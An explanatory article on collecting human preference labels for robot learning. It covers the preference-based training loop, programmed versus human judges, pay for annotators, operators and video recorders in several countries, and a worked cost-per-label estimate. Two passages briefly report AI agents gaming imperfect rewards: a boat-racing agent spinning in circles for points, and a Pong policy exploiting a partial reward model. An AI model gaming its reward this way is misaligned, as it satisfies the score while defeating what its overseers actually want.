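# Human Preference Data for Physical Robots: Who Provides It, What It Costs and How Good It Is

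## What is preference data for a robot, and why is it hard to collect?

Preference data for a robot consists of recorded human judgments about how the robot behaved. Most commonly, a person watches two attempts at the same task, such as folding a pair of shorts, and records which was better. Researchers use a computer to fit a scoring rule to many such judgments, then train the robot further to behave in ways that score higher. They call this preference-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning generally, a program tries actions and shifts toward the ones that earn more reward. Chatbot developers use the same approach on pairs of written answers.

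A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into actions. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task. A preference label is a person's recorded judgment that one rollout is better than another, and the person who gives it is an annotator. A reward model is trained on human judgments to score new behavior.

For most household tasks, nobody knows how to write a rule by hand that scores the robot's performance. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sets a table. Its score ought to cover where the cutlery ends up, how gently the robot handles the plates, whether it points a knife at anybody on the way, and how long it takes. A rule that leaves something out can reward the wrong behaviour. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and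 Taylor, 2024) cites a boat-racing game in which the trained program earned the most points by spinning in a circle, on fire and hitting other boats, instead of racing, which anyone watching would have rated poorly.

### The training loop

Training from preferences runs in a cycle:

1. The robot runs its current policy, and cameras and sensors record the rollouts.
2. Software selects pairs of rollouts, or short clips from them, and shows each pair to an annotator, who picks the better one or calls a tie.
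3. A training program adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the answers so far as well as possible.
4. A second training program adjusts the policy so that the robot's behavior earns higher predicted scores.
5. The robot runs the new policy, and annotators judge what it now does.

The third step needs some link between scores and answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

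P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A is the reward model's total score for rollout A, and r_B is its total for B. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person will prefer A. If A scores 1 point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. A 2-point gap gives 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance of winning.

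To fit the scores, the training program computes a penalty for each label, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If rollout A scores 1 point higher than rollout B, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Reducing the total penalty raises the scores of preferred rollouts and lowers the scores of rejected ones. The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every rollout changes none of them. A preference label therefore doesn't show whether either rollout was good, since the robot may have dropped the plate in both.

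### The 2017 experiment

The usual starting point is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Learning from people's comparisons was already several years old, but earlier experiments had asked people to compare whole attempts at fairly small problems. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and trained deep neural networks on their choices. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels per task gave results close to those from training on the true, programmed reward.

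They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' own time. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, counts this as 900 bits of feedback, or only one bit per answer.

Two details of the method matter for later work. First, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% above to about 71% and keeps every prediction at or below 95%, however large the gap. Second, people have to keep providing labels throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what it missed. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

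The experiment's low cost depended on the simulator. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and the rest of its experience cost almost nothing to generate because a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damage.

### Kinds of feedback

Comparisons are one of several ways to give a robot feedback on its performance. The table lists the main ones, roughly ordered by how much human effort they require.

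| Feedback | What the person does | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Success mark | Says whether the rollout achieved the task | One yes or no, with no hint of where things went wrong |
| Pairwise comparison | Watches two rollouts and picks the better | An order between the two, but not the size of the gap |
| Rating | Gives one rollout a grade or number | A place on a scale, if the person holds the scale steady |
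| Progress label | Marks stretches that advanced, stalled or set back the task | The location of the good and bad parts |
| Intervention | Watches the robot live and takes over when needed | A moment when the behavior became unacceptable, and often a correction |
| Demonstration | Does the task, by hand or by steering the robot | A full sequence of actions to imitate |

This order is approximate. Marking a ten-minute rollout as a success or failure takes longer than comparing two short clips, and a rating requires watching only one rollout instead of the two needed for a comparison. Christiano and colleagues still preferred comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing than when giving absolute scores.

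Feedback that takes less effort to give generally carries less information. According to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, specializing a robot with demonstrations usually means collecting hundreds of them per task, mostly by teleoperation (a person controlling the robot in real time), while comparisons and ratings are easy to give but may require many more rounds. A success mark does not show which of several thousand movements deserved the credit, so the training program has to infer it. Torne and colleagues stress that a single "overall" preference does not record how the annotator weighed one quality against another, for example when one rollout is faster and the other is safer. They propose collecting a separate preference for each quality, in the annotator's own words.

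Interventions are hard to classify in the table because the person both judges the robot and controls it. Taking over implies that the robot's preceding behavior was bad, and the steering that follows is a short demonstration. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) turns the takeovers into comparisons by ranking a stretch of behavior that triggered a takeover as worse than one that did not, while allowing for people who step in late.

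A demonstration shows one way to do a task but contains no judgment about which of two ways is better, so on its own it is not preference data. The two are easy to confuse because the same laboratory often collects both, but they require different work, skills and equipment.

### What changes with a physical robot

A robot has to produce each item for judgment in real time, and it can do only one thing at a time. A chatbot can write two answers in seconds, thousands of copies can run at once, and even a terrible answer breaks nothing. Someone also has to reset the robot's scene between attempts. In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, that means returning the two plates, cutlery and cup that the robot has laid out to their starting places.

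If a rollout and a reset each take one minute, collecting 700 comparisons with two fresh rollouts each would occupy the robot for about 47 hours. Reusing rollouts helps a great deal, since 50 of them make 1,225 different pairs. But those pairs all show the old policy, and the Pong result shows the risk of judging only old behavior. Torne and colleagues conclude that training methods that need a lot of data suit simulators and language models but are too wasteful for real robots, so they use methods that learn from stored rollouts instead.

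Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a very small real-robot experiment in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded 50 teleoperated attempts per task on a robot arm, half of them failures, and asked a person for 5 preference labels on lifting a banana and 10 on opening a drawer. Software then extended those labels to thousands of unlabeled pairs. With the extended labels, the arm lifted the banana in 8 of 10 tests, compared with 5 of 10 with the human labels alone. The result is encouraging, but with only ten tests of each, luck could account for much of the difference.

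Failures can also do more damage with a physical robot. Christiano and colleagues could begin with an untrained policy that moved at random, but a strong arm moving that way could break nearby objects or injure people. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) recommend starting to gather feedback in simulation because it is safe. They add that realistic set-ups yield more representative judgments but require floor space and working equipment.

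Judging the robot's behavior is also difficult. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated arm moves cans into bins. The session took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds a pair. Participants overlooked details and changed their criteria as they went. One treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he assumed the robot couldn't grasp it, then changed his priorities after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. His earlier labels presumably reflected his old priorities. Participants also said they would consider contact force and power use if they knew them, but neither is visible on video. An annotator standing beside the robot might notice more, but would have to be present for every attempt.

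### Programmed judges in place of people

Because human preferences are hard to collect, many researchers use a programmed judge instead of people. Zhu and colleagues observed in October 2026 that most robotics research on human preferences does this "due to cost constraints", apart from some qualitative demonstrations. The researcher takes a simulated task that already has a reward formula and hides the formula from the learner. The judge then adds up the reward for each option in a pair and prefers the one with the larger total. Zhu and colleagues also use a programmed expert for one task, a simulated humanoid that people find too difficult to control.

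Their observation cites a few papers but gives no count. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024, not all of them about robots, and found that 22 had tested their methods on people other than the authors. Of those 22, 41% included non-experts. So "most" is only just right if it means studies with no outside participants. It is probably safer as a claim about where most labels come from, because a study can run its main comparisons on a programmed judge and add a handful of volunteers at the end. For example, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a test with five volunteers and 400 comparisons, in which the screen displayed each clip's total reward above it as a "soft reference".

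*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of human and programmed judges, using 2,033 crowd workers and a simulated walking figure. In the first round, the crowd's majority answer matched the programmed judge's for 71% of pairs when the goal was standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The programmed judge never called a tie in that round, while the crowd often did. Policies trained on the crowd's labels did better early on than those trained on the programmed judge's labels. After the last round of labels they fell behind, scoring 0.61 against 0.96 on standing and 0.80 against 0.91 on walking, where 1 means parity with training on the true reward. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that programmed judges are good enough for developing methods, but that results may not carry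 over to people once the behavior is nearly right.

However, the experiment graded every policy by the same formula that produced the programmed labels, so policies trained on human labels would score lower if people wanted something slightly different from the formula. Even so, human labels beat programmed ones on a four-legged robot in the 2017 experiment, apparently because the instructions asked people to favor an upright posture. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that eight participants often gave different ratings to rollouts that the formula scored alike, although the trained policies performed about equally well.

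Zhu and colleagues criticize programmed judges for lacking human noise, but researchers can add some. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes simulated users with varied tastes, with 16% or 28% of their labels altered to imitate mistakes. This tests whether a method still works when some answers are wrong, but not whether people see what they need to see in a video or whether their criteria stay the same. Simulated users also can't supply a preference that nobody thought to program.

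The more serious gap is in the choice of tasks. A programmed judge requires a reward formula, so it works only on tasks that could have done without preference data. It can't assess neat folding, considerate handling of knives or whether a bystander feels safe. Even studies with real participants rarely measure bystanders' sense of safety; only one of the 20 that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed did. A programmed judge also doesn't need to be recruited, trained or paid, so researchers may report that a method needs 1,000 labels without ever having collected that many from people.

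## Who does the work, and what are they paid?

Most published wage figures for robot training cover people who demonstrate tasks or steer robots. Figures for people who judge a robot's performance are much scarcer, and news reports often fail to distinguish the two jobs. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026), which carries a New York Times report from the Indian city of Karur, uses "data annotation" both for office staff who judge robot footage and for people who only record demonstrations, by strapping phones to their heads and filming themselves chopping vegetables.

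### Researchers

In a small laboratory study, the annotator may be one of the researchers. About half of the studies in Muslimani and Taylor's survey had no outside participants. One person can reset the scene, start the robot, watch the rollout and record the label. This produces real preference data, but usually not much of it. The few labels per task in Luu and colleagues' robot-arm experiment probably took minutes to provide.

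When researchers label the data themselves, their salary or student stipend covers the labeling along with their other work. An hour of their time still costs more than an hour from most of the people described below. Researchers also know what the method should learn and may label more consistently than a stranger would. This could bias the study by making the method look better than it would with ordinary users.

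### Hired video reviewers

The clearest account of people who assess robots for a living describes Objectways, a data company in Karur with 2,600 employees and mainly US clients. New York Times reporters who visited in July 2026 watched staff review footage from humanoid robots and self-driving cars and note in each frame how well the AI model was doing its task. The Star reports that the company's skilled entry-level office jobs pay $210 to $260 a month, a comfortable salary in a city of around 440,000 people. One employee the reporters met had a master's degree in data analytics, and another had an engineering degree.

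These judgments are closer to progress labels than preference labels, because the employee assesses one recording at a time. The salary band covers entry-level office work at Objectways in general, not just judging robots.

The work is slow. Mohamed Afsar, who oversees 600 employees at the company's offices in Coimbatore, told the reporters that 200 people can process 70 hours of video a day. That is 21 minutes per person. Clients send about 1,000 hours a day, which would take nearly 2,900 people at that rate, more than the whole company employs. Comparing two short clips takes only seconds but yields much less detail.

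Another employer is micro1, a data company that connects contractors with AI developers. In September 2026 it set out to recruit 10,000 people to review and label robot videos. The pay for that work is not known. The closest indication is a separate posting in which micro1 offers contractors $12 to $15 an hour to work remotely on a customer's robotics project. The job board AITraining.jobs reprinted that posting as *AI Video Evaluator* and checked it on December 5, 2026.

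The contractor watches short clips in which human hands or robot grippers handle doors, drawers and other everyday objects. For each clip, the contractor applies a written rubric and notes when the first visible physical error occurs, such as a door opening before the hand reaches the handle. The contractor also compares two anonymous clips that continue from the same starting point, picks the more credible one or marks a tie, and names the event that decided the choice. micro1 asks for at least a year of experience in annotation or rating.

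This task has the same form as the pairwise comparison in the training loop, with a written reason added, but the clips are AI-generated rather than recordings of real robots. The contractor judges whether a video is physically believable, and the customer uses the answers to train video models for robotics. The rubric covers whether the scene ends in a reasonable state, but not whether one successful attempt was gentler or neater than another. So neither the Karur salary nor the micro1 rate is quite a wage for choosing the better of two real rollouts, though both are for closely related work.

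Human reviewers may stay in demand for some time, even where software labels the footage first. Memories.ai, a San Francisco company that sells first-person video, uses AI models to label the actions in its footage. Rick Zhuang of the chipmaker Nvidia, which works with Memories.ai, told Shao (*In the Race for Robot Training Data*, 2026) that trustworthy labels are hardest to produce when hands move subtly, objects are partly hidden or one action runs into the next. He considers human review essential in those cases.

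### Operators in robot data centers

Operators produce demonstrations by steering a robot through a task. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at the San Francisco startup Encord, who can spend eight hours a day having a robot pour coffee. He moves a pair of mechanical controllers, and nearby robot arms copy him, lifting the pot, pouring the coffee and putting the pot back. He then checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and repeats the task hundreds of times. Colleagues in a replica home in Hayward, California, open and close refrigerator doors, sort silverware and turn a tap on and off. One operator plugs cables into a server rack all day.

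Flores also judges every attempt. He deletes the recording if the robot spills, and more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds also make a recording unusable. His judgments amount to success labels, but he throws away all the failures. That suits a customer who wants a robot to imitate good behavior, but it wastes data that preference learning could use, because a reward model needs bad rollouts to compare with good ones. Keeping the failed recordings, with a note of what went wrong, would presumably cost Encord very little.

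The Miami Herald does not give Flores's wage, but there is an older US figure for a related job. In August 2024, *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported that Tesla was advertising pay of up to $48 an hour for work on its Optimus humanoid robot. People in those suits demonstrate movements with their own bodies rather than rating the robot's.

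China has built this kind of center on a larger scale, with more than 40 state-owned facilities where hundreds of people guide robots through tasks on site. Private companies run them too. The e-commerce company JD.com has operated one in Suqian, Jiangsu province, since October 2025. Xinhua's *Glimpse of e-commerce giant JD.com's robot data collection center* (2026) shows technicians there collecting housework data in rooms that imitate real homes.

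### Remote operators abroad

Operators can work in a different country from the robot. In Manila, about 60 employees of Astro Robotics monitor robots that restock convenience stores in Tokyo, and step in when something goes wrong, about 4% of the time. They earn between $250 and $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, which summarizes an October 2025 investigation by the news site Rest of World. Human Progress quotes the same investigation's description of a typical intervention, in which a robot drops a can and someone in Manila puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help recover it.

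The workers therefore spend most of a shift watching, and each takeover is an intervention. The robots' maker, Telexistence, has collected extensive data from them and passes it to a San Francisco startup that is building fully autonomous robots. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the startup uses the data only for imitation or also treats the takeovers as judgments, as Zhu and colleagues do.

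US companies have made similar arrangements. Tutor Intelligence has a hall of 100 robots in Watertown, Massachusetts, and a team that steers them remotely, with ten operators in Boston and the rest in Mexico and the Philippines. The Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that Gatsby, a San Francisco cleaning service, had an operator in Mexico steer a humanoid to clean an American home. Encord planned to open a teleoperation center in Hayward first, then move the work to cheaper places abroad or in the Midwest once its staff had learned where the robots tend to fail.

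### People who film their own hands

By far the largest group is data recorders, who never touch a robot. They wear a camera on the head, chest or wrist and film themselves doing ordinary tasks, and developers then try to translate their hand movements into robot movements. Their recordings are all demonstration data, not preference data.

Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, 25, films herself in her kitchen in Chennai and sends the recordings to Objectways through an app that announces "hands not detected" when her hands leave the picture. She earns 250 rupees, just over two dollars, for an hour of video, according to Agence France-Presse (AFP) in Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). The Star reports that the company pays people who record at home $2.50 an hour, and only for usable footage. Others work in an Objectways studio with imitation apartments, where the company changes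 the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming to give its clients some variety. Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate, folds towels there on nearly every part of a bed. She records around 90 videos a day of about four minutes each, or six hours of footage.

Recorders in India may also earn a salary. Instawork, a staffing company, has advertised fixed shifts in kitchens and other household settings for 25,000 a month (presumably rupees) plus daily incentives. Applicants need a secondary-school certificate and basic iPhone skills, and must be fit enough to stand and repeat the same movements. Recorders must also name each task aloud on camera, so they supply both a demonstration and a simple label for it.

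In China, Wang Yanan delivered food before he joined the data company Shanxi Boyue Technology. He can record more than 200 clips on a good day in a home. He told Hu (2026, *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*) that he usually makes 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month, or around 5,000 when tasks are scarce or difficult. Another company, Longyu Big Data, offers 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month to people who collect data at home. One of its recorders, a mother of two, picks up toy cars and building blocks with a hand-held gripper while her children sleep.

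Rates are higher in the United States. Reece Rogers, a WIRED writer, spent a week as a recorder, during which he tied and untied his shoes about 20 times. In *He filmed himself doing household tasks* (2026), KAZU's transcript of an NPR interview, he mentioned a rate of about $20 per hour of uploaded video. He guessed that a one-minute clip might earn a dollar or two, but at that rate it would earn about 33 cents.

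micro1 recruits recorders as well as reviewers. TechSpot lists Brazil, Argentina, India and the United States among the places where it pays people to wear smart glasses, and one recorder in Nigeria reported $15 an hour. If other recorders in Nigeria earn as much, location doesn't determine pay as strictly as the Indian figures suggest.

### JD.com's program in Suqian

JD.com has the most ambitious recording plan. It intends to produce 10 million hours of robot training data in two years with Suqian's local government. Rest of World reported in June 2026 that residents of a "data collection neighborhood" earn money by filming their chores, and that workers at an elderly care center and a kiwifruit farm wear head-mounted cameras on the job. The company wants 100,000 of its employees and 500,000 other people to take part. Yicai's *China's JD.Com Puts Embodied AI at Core of Strategic Layout*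 (2026) covers a November speech in which the chairman of JD.com's technical committee named data collection as one of three pillars of the company's robotics plans.

If all 600,000 people took part equally, each would record only about 17 hours over the two years. For most of them that would be occasional extra income, which is how JD.com presents it. But a smaller number of people could do most of the filming.

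The Rest of World article doesn't give a pay rate for the Suqian residents in JD.com's program. It does give one for Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in her 50s who films her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour, but she lives in neighboring Shandong province and the article doesn't connect her with JD.com. Her rate is evidence of what such work can pay in eastern China in 2026, but JD.com's could be higher or lower.

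### People with a robot at home

Some people pay to supply data. Daniel Wang, who lives in Beijing, paid 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit from a humanoid made by X Square Robot. The robot spent an hour folding about three pieces of clothing and another hour arranging his shoes. An accompanying human housekeeper did most of the chores. The robot was there mainly to collect training data from a real household. Wang told Rest of World that he felt he had made "some contribution to physical AI."

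Buyers of Neo, a $20,000 home humanoid from 1X, may also contribute training data. For complicated jobs such as cleaning a bathroom, the owner has to let a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset see through the robot's cameras and control it. This also helps train the robot. Fortune (2025) noted that Neo did none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter.

Wang and the Neo buyers provide the place where the robot works, and the company's staff or software controls what it does. Neither account mentions the company asking the customer which attempt was better. That seems a missed opportunity, because a customer's answer to a short question after each job would be real preference data, and the person who will wear the shirts is better placed than anyone in Karur or Manila to judge how a robot folded them.

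### The pay figures side by side

The table groups the figures by what the person does. Dollar amounts are the sources' own or use the exchange rates that they imply.

| Work | Place and date | Pay | In US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging:** assessing robot and car footage | Karur, India, 2026 | Monthly salary | $210–260 a month | The Star |
| **Judging:** rating and comparing AI-generated clips | Remote, December 2026 | Hourly contract | $12–15 an hour | AITraining.jobs |
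| **Steering:** supervising store robots and taking over | Manila, 2025 | Monthly pay | $250–315 a month | Slashdot |
| **Demonstrating:** filming at home | Chennai, India, 2026 | 250 rupees per hour of video | Just over $2 an hour | Dawn |
| **Demonstrating:** filming at home | Objectways, India, 2026 | Freelance, usable footage only | $2.50 an hour | The Star |
| **Demonstrating:** filming on fixed shifts | India, undated | 25,000 a month (presumably rupees) plus incentives | Roughly $250 a month | Instawork |
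| **Demonstrating:** filming at home | Shandong, China, 2026 | 20 yuan an hour | $3 an hour | Rest of World |
| **Demonstrating:** collecting data at home for Longyu | China, 2026 | 3,000–4,000 yuan a month | $442–590 a month | Hu |
| **Demonstrating:** filming in homes, hotels and parks for Boyue | China, 2026 | Usually 6,000–7,000 yuan a month | About $880–1,030 a month | Hu |
| **Demonstrating:** filming at home | United States, 2026 | Per hour of uploaded video | About $20 an hour | KAZU |
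| **Demonstrating:** wearing a motion-capture suit for Tesla | United States, 2024 | Advertised hourly wage | Up to $48 an hour | Rogelberg |

Comparing the monthly salaries with the hourly rates requires a guess about hours worked. An Objectways office salary is about $1.20 to $1.50 an hour for a 40-hour week, or $1.00 to $1.25 for a 48-hour week. A housewife who films her cooking for the same company earns around twice as much per hour of usable video as a graduate who assesses robots earns per hour of work. If each usable hour takes her two hours of preparation, filming and retakes, most of that advantage disappears. She also has no guarantee of more work next week.

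By the same arithmetic, someone working six hours a day, 25 days a month at Gao's 20 yuan an hour would earn 3,000 yuan, which matches the bottom of Longyu's monthly range.

The two employers' pay for judging differs widely. At $13.50 an hour, the middle of micro1's range, a contractor would earn the top monthly salary in Karur in 19 hours. micro1 does not exclude India, so some people could in principle do either job. Part of the gap may reflect the year of experience and the written English that micro1 requires. Part of it probably compensates contractors for insecurity, since they work flexible hours without a monthly wage. Two employers are too few to establish a market rate, and a budget for preference labels based on one of them could be wrong by a factor of ten.

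AITraining.jobs also gives a median of $14 an hour for the robotics-data roles open on its site, with typical pay from $12 to $75. These figures combine judging with other kinds of work. They cover only platforms that advertise online in English, so they leave out people like Gao.

### Contracts, subcontractors and turnover

Office staff at Objectways have salaried jobs and some prospect of promotion. Afsar, for example, rose within the company. Astro Robotics' advertisement for the Manila job, *Robot Operator*, offers full-time work. Most recorders work under looser arrangements. Part-time stay-at-home mothers make up nearly 60% of Longyu's team of about 100, and Objectways treats its home recorders as freelancers.

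There are often several companies between the worker and the robot maker. Wang Huijun, the head of Boyue, told Hu that many robotics firms and data suppliers hire collectors through outsourcing. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Qanat Consulting Services has 2,000 contributors and sells recordings to about a dozen larger data firms, including Objectways. The robot maker may not know what the workers who made the recordings were paid. When someone annotating preference data isn't sure whether a knocked-over cup counts as a failure, the answer has to come from the people who will train the reward model, and each company in between delays it.

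Turnover would also matter, because every new annotator has to learn the standard. But none of these employers has published how long its workers stay. Objectways hired 300 people in the month before the New York Times report, about a ninth of its workforce, which could mean fast growth, frequent departures or both. Half of the robotics-data postings on the job board come down within 7.6 days, but this doesn't measure how long workers stay.

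Employers are also looking for cheaper places. Wang Huijun expects collection jobs to move to China's third- and fourth-tier cities because land and labor cost less there, and ThePrint describes Indian annotation work, not only for robots, moving to smaller cities. US companies send much of their recording to developing countries, while Chinese companies can do it in China. Analysts cited by Rest of World think this may help Chinese companies build robots better suited to Chinese households.

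The same argument should apply more strongly to judging. A recording of a competently folded towel is useful to developers anywhere, but which of two folds is better depends partly on local habit. Unless the client writes down what a household in Ohio would prefer, an annotator in Karur can only guess.

### Consent and cameras in the home

Recorders agree to film, but critics question how free the choice is. Ynetnews' *Smartphone strapped to head, mango in hand, and $2 per hour wage* argues that economic need can blur the line between consent and necessity. Sriramyachandra's comment can support either side, since she plainly thinks the offer is good but also has few others: "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?"

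Consent is weaker in factories, where the employer decides whether to bring in cameras. In DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026), factory workers with body-mounted cameras describe fears of surveillance, job losses and a lack of legal protection. Footage of every hand movement, recorded to train robots, could also show managers which workers are slow. Some factory owners in southern China object to the equipment too, because they worry it will slow people down.

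A camera also records people who have not agreed to be filmed. Shao notes that first-person video can capture coworkers and passersby. In a home, it can capture children, guests and whatever is lying on the table. The amount of recording is growing quickly. Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours in one month, and the robot maker Figure has a deal with the property company Brookfield to capture activity in 100,000 homes.

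*What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (Sandoval, 2026) raises the problem of hidden human operators behind home robots that look autonomous. An owner who invites a 1X employee to take control knows when it happens, but guests may not. Preference labeling would add more viewers, because annotators have to watch the rollouts afterward, possibly in another country and frame by frame. A company could blur faces or crop the picture to the robot's hands, though cropping might also remove something the annotator needs to see, such as a child standing next to the robot.

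### The objection that workers train their replacements

Many of these workers are helping to build machines that could do their jobs or their neighbors' jobs. The Manila operators are the clearest case, since their data goes to a company that wants robots to run without operators. Rogers came to feel he was helping to replace house cleaners. Ponni, 55, makes flower garlands at a roadside in Bengaluru and has earned money doing it with a phone strapped to her forehead. She told AFP that the next generation, who might have to do similar work, "will face a problem."

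Other workers see it differently. Sriramyachandra says she may get a robot herself one day. Gao says nobody had paid her to cook and do laundry before, and she can look after her teenage son while she earns. Aiswarya Palaniswamy, who assesses footage at Objectways, expects her job to last because there will always be data. Reporters met several of the workers on visits to their employer, which may partly explain why they sounded content. But people who would otherwise have no paid work are earning money now, and any loss to robots is distant and uncertain.

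Employers have responded in several ways to the concern that robots will take people's jobs. Objectways' founder told AFP that robots are supposed to take over some jobs "so humans can go and do better things." Juan Paolo Villonco, founder of Astro Robotics, says in Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* that his robots fill vacancies because it is hard to find people in Japan to stack shelves. Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, a data company in Bengaluru, denies that robots will take jobs and imagines a welder in India managing a robot welder in Prague.

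Villonco's reply is reasonable for Tokyo, where the population is aging and workers are scarce. It is much less convincing in India, where about 2 million people turn 18 every month and steady jobs are hard to find. Agarwal's welder would have roughly the job that the Manila operators have now, and Telexistence is already supplying the data to make that job unnecessary. Carson Lin, a data supplier in the Chinese city of Dongguan, is more direct with factory owners. He offers them payment for the recordings and the prospect of trained robots one day working in their factories.

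The replacement may also be a long way off. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that learning from teleoperation and first-person video at this scale is "not a super-crazy idea" but is "very unproven." If the approach fails, the recorders will have been paid for footage of little value and will keep their other work. Demand for recordings of towel folding should fall if it succeeds, but robots in real homes will then produce many more rollouts for people to judge. S. Krishnan, who leads India's information technology ministry, wants the country to avoid adding too many AI jobs that could vanish as back-office jobs did, and to look for "higher-value-added jobs." Assessing robots in Karur pays $210 to $260 a month, so it does not yet clearly qualify.

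## What does one usable label cost?

A usable label is a judgment that passes the buyer's checks and is used in training. Most of its cost comes from running the robot to produce behavior worth judging, and from paying people to watch the recordings and choose between them. Companies quote prices for demonstrations but rarely for preference labels, so the best available estimate starts from wages, time and equipment.

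### The calculation

For a batch of N rollouts and P judged pairs:

Cost per usable label = [N × (t_run + t_reset) × (w_op + c_robot) + P × t_judge × w_ann × k] / (P × m × s)

The first term in the square brackets is the cost of recording the rollouts, and the second is the cost of judging them. The denominator is the number of usable labels. The table defines each symbol and gives its value in a worked example. All the values are assumptions, roughly what a small US laboratory might face if it hired annotators at micro1's rates.

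| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Rollouts recorded | 50 |
| P | Pairs judged | 100 |
| t_run | Length of one rollout | 1 minute |
| t_reset | Time to reset the scene afterward | 1 minute |
| w_op | Hourly wage of the operator who supervises the robot and resets the scene | $20 |
| c_robot | Hourly cost of the robot and its site | $10 |
| t_judge | Time one annotator takes to judge one pair | 1 minute |
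| w_ann | Annotator's hourly wage | $15 |
| k | Annotators who judge each pair | 3 |
| m | Labels per pair, after combining the annotators' answers | 1 |
| s | Share of labels accepted | 80% |

Each rollout takes two minutes of the operator's and robot's time. At a combined $30 an hour, that is $1 per rollout, or $50 for all 50. Three annotators each spend a minute on every pair, at 25 cents a minute, so labeling the 100 pairs costs $75. The total is $125 for 80 accepted labels, or $1.56 each.

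The $10 an hour for the robot and its site is the least certain of these numbers. The Chinese company Leju sold its Kuavo humanoids for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), an analysis from the newsletter Inside China's Machine, spreads that price over three years and gets 281 yuan a day, or about $41. That is $5 an hour over an eight-hour day, which leaves another $5 for the site and repairs. But a robot also loses value while idle. If the laboratory uses it for only 100 minutes that day, the batch has to cover the whole day's $80, and each label costs $2.35.

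Slow resets also raise the cost of a label. The Miami Herald describes an operator at Encord who scatters batteries, pens and scissors over a desk, then walks back to the controls and has the robot arms tidy them into an organizer. If each reset in the earlier example took four minutes instead of one, a label would cost $2.50.

Cutting annotator pay by 90% would lower the cost per label by only 54%, because the robot would still cost the same. At $1.50 an hour, roughly the top of the Karur range for a 40-hour week, the judging would cost $7.50 instead of $75, and each label would cost 72 cents. Asking three separate questions about each pair could save about as much. If annotators took 90 seconds to answer all three, each label would cost 68 cents at the original wage, though the three labels would partly overlap.

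### Repeated labels, review and rejected work

Three annotators per pair is a simple way to catch slips, but a laboratory can get the same majority answers for less. It can ask two people first and bring in a third only when they disagree. If that happens on a quarter of pairs, the average is 2.25 annotators per pair and the cost falls to $1.33 a label. (This ignores ties, which would need a rule of their own.)

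Review adds about 3 cents to each label if a reviewer checks one pair in ten at the same speed and pay as the annotators. Rejecting labels costs much more because the laboratory has already paid for the rollouts and the judging. If only half the labels pass instead of 80%, each usable label costs $2.50.

A bad recording does more damage than a bad judgment because it spoils every pair it appears in. If someone knocks the camera during 5 of the 50 rollouts, the 10% of recordings that are useless affect 19% of the possible pairs. It is worth checking the recordings before the annotators start.

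Work can also fail at more than one stage. In *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, 易 (2026) describes recording household tasks for a crowd platform run by the data company Mifeng. The platform approved a little over 20 of the about 30 minutes filmed. A client can still send back a batch that the platform has approved, so the hours recorded, approved and accepted often differ. If a platform approved 75% of the work and the client accepted 80% of that, only 60% would be usable, and each usable hour would cost two-thirds more than each recorded hour.

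As with those demonstrations, the customer's engineers may reject preference labels that the data company's reviewers have passed. Robot makers interviewed for Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) complained that the data they buy varies in quality.

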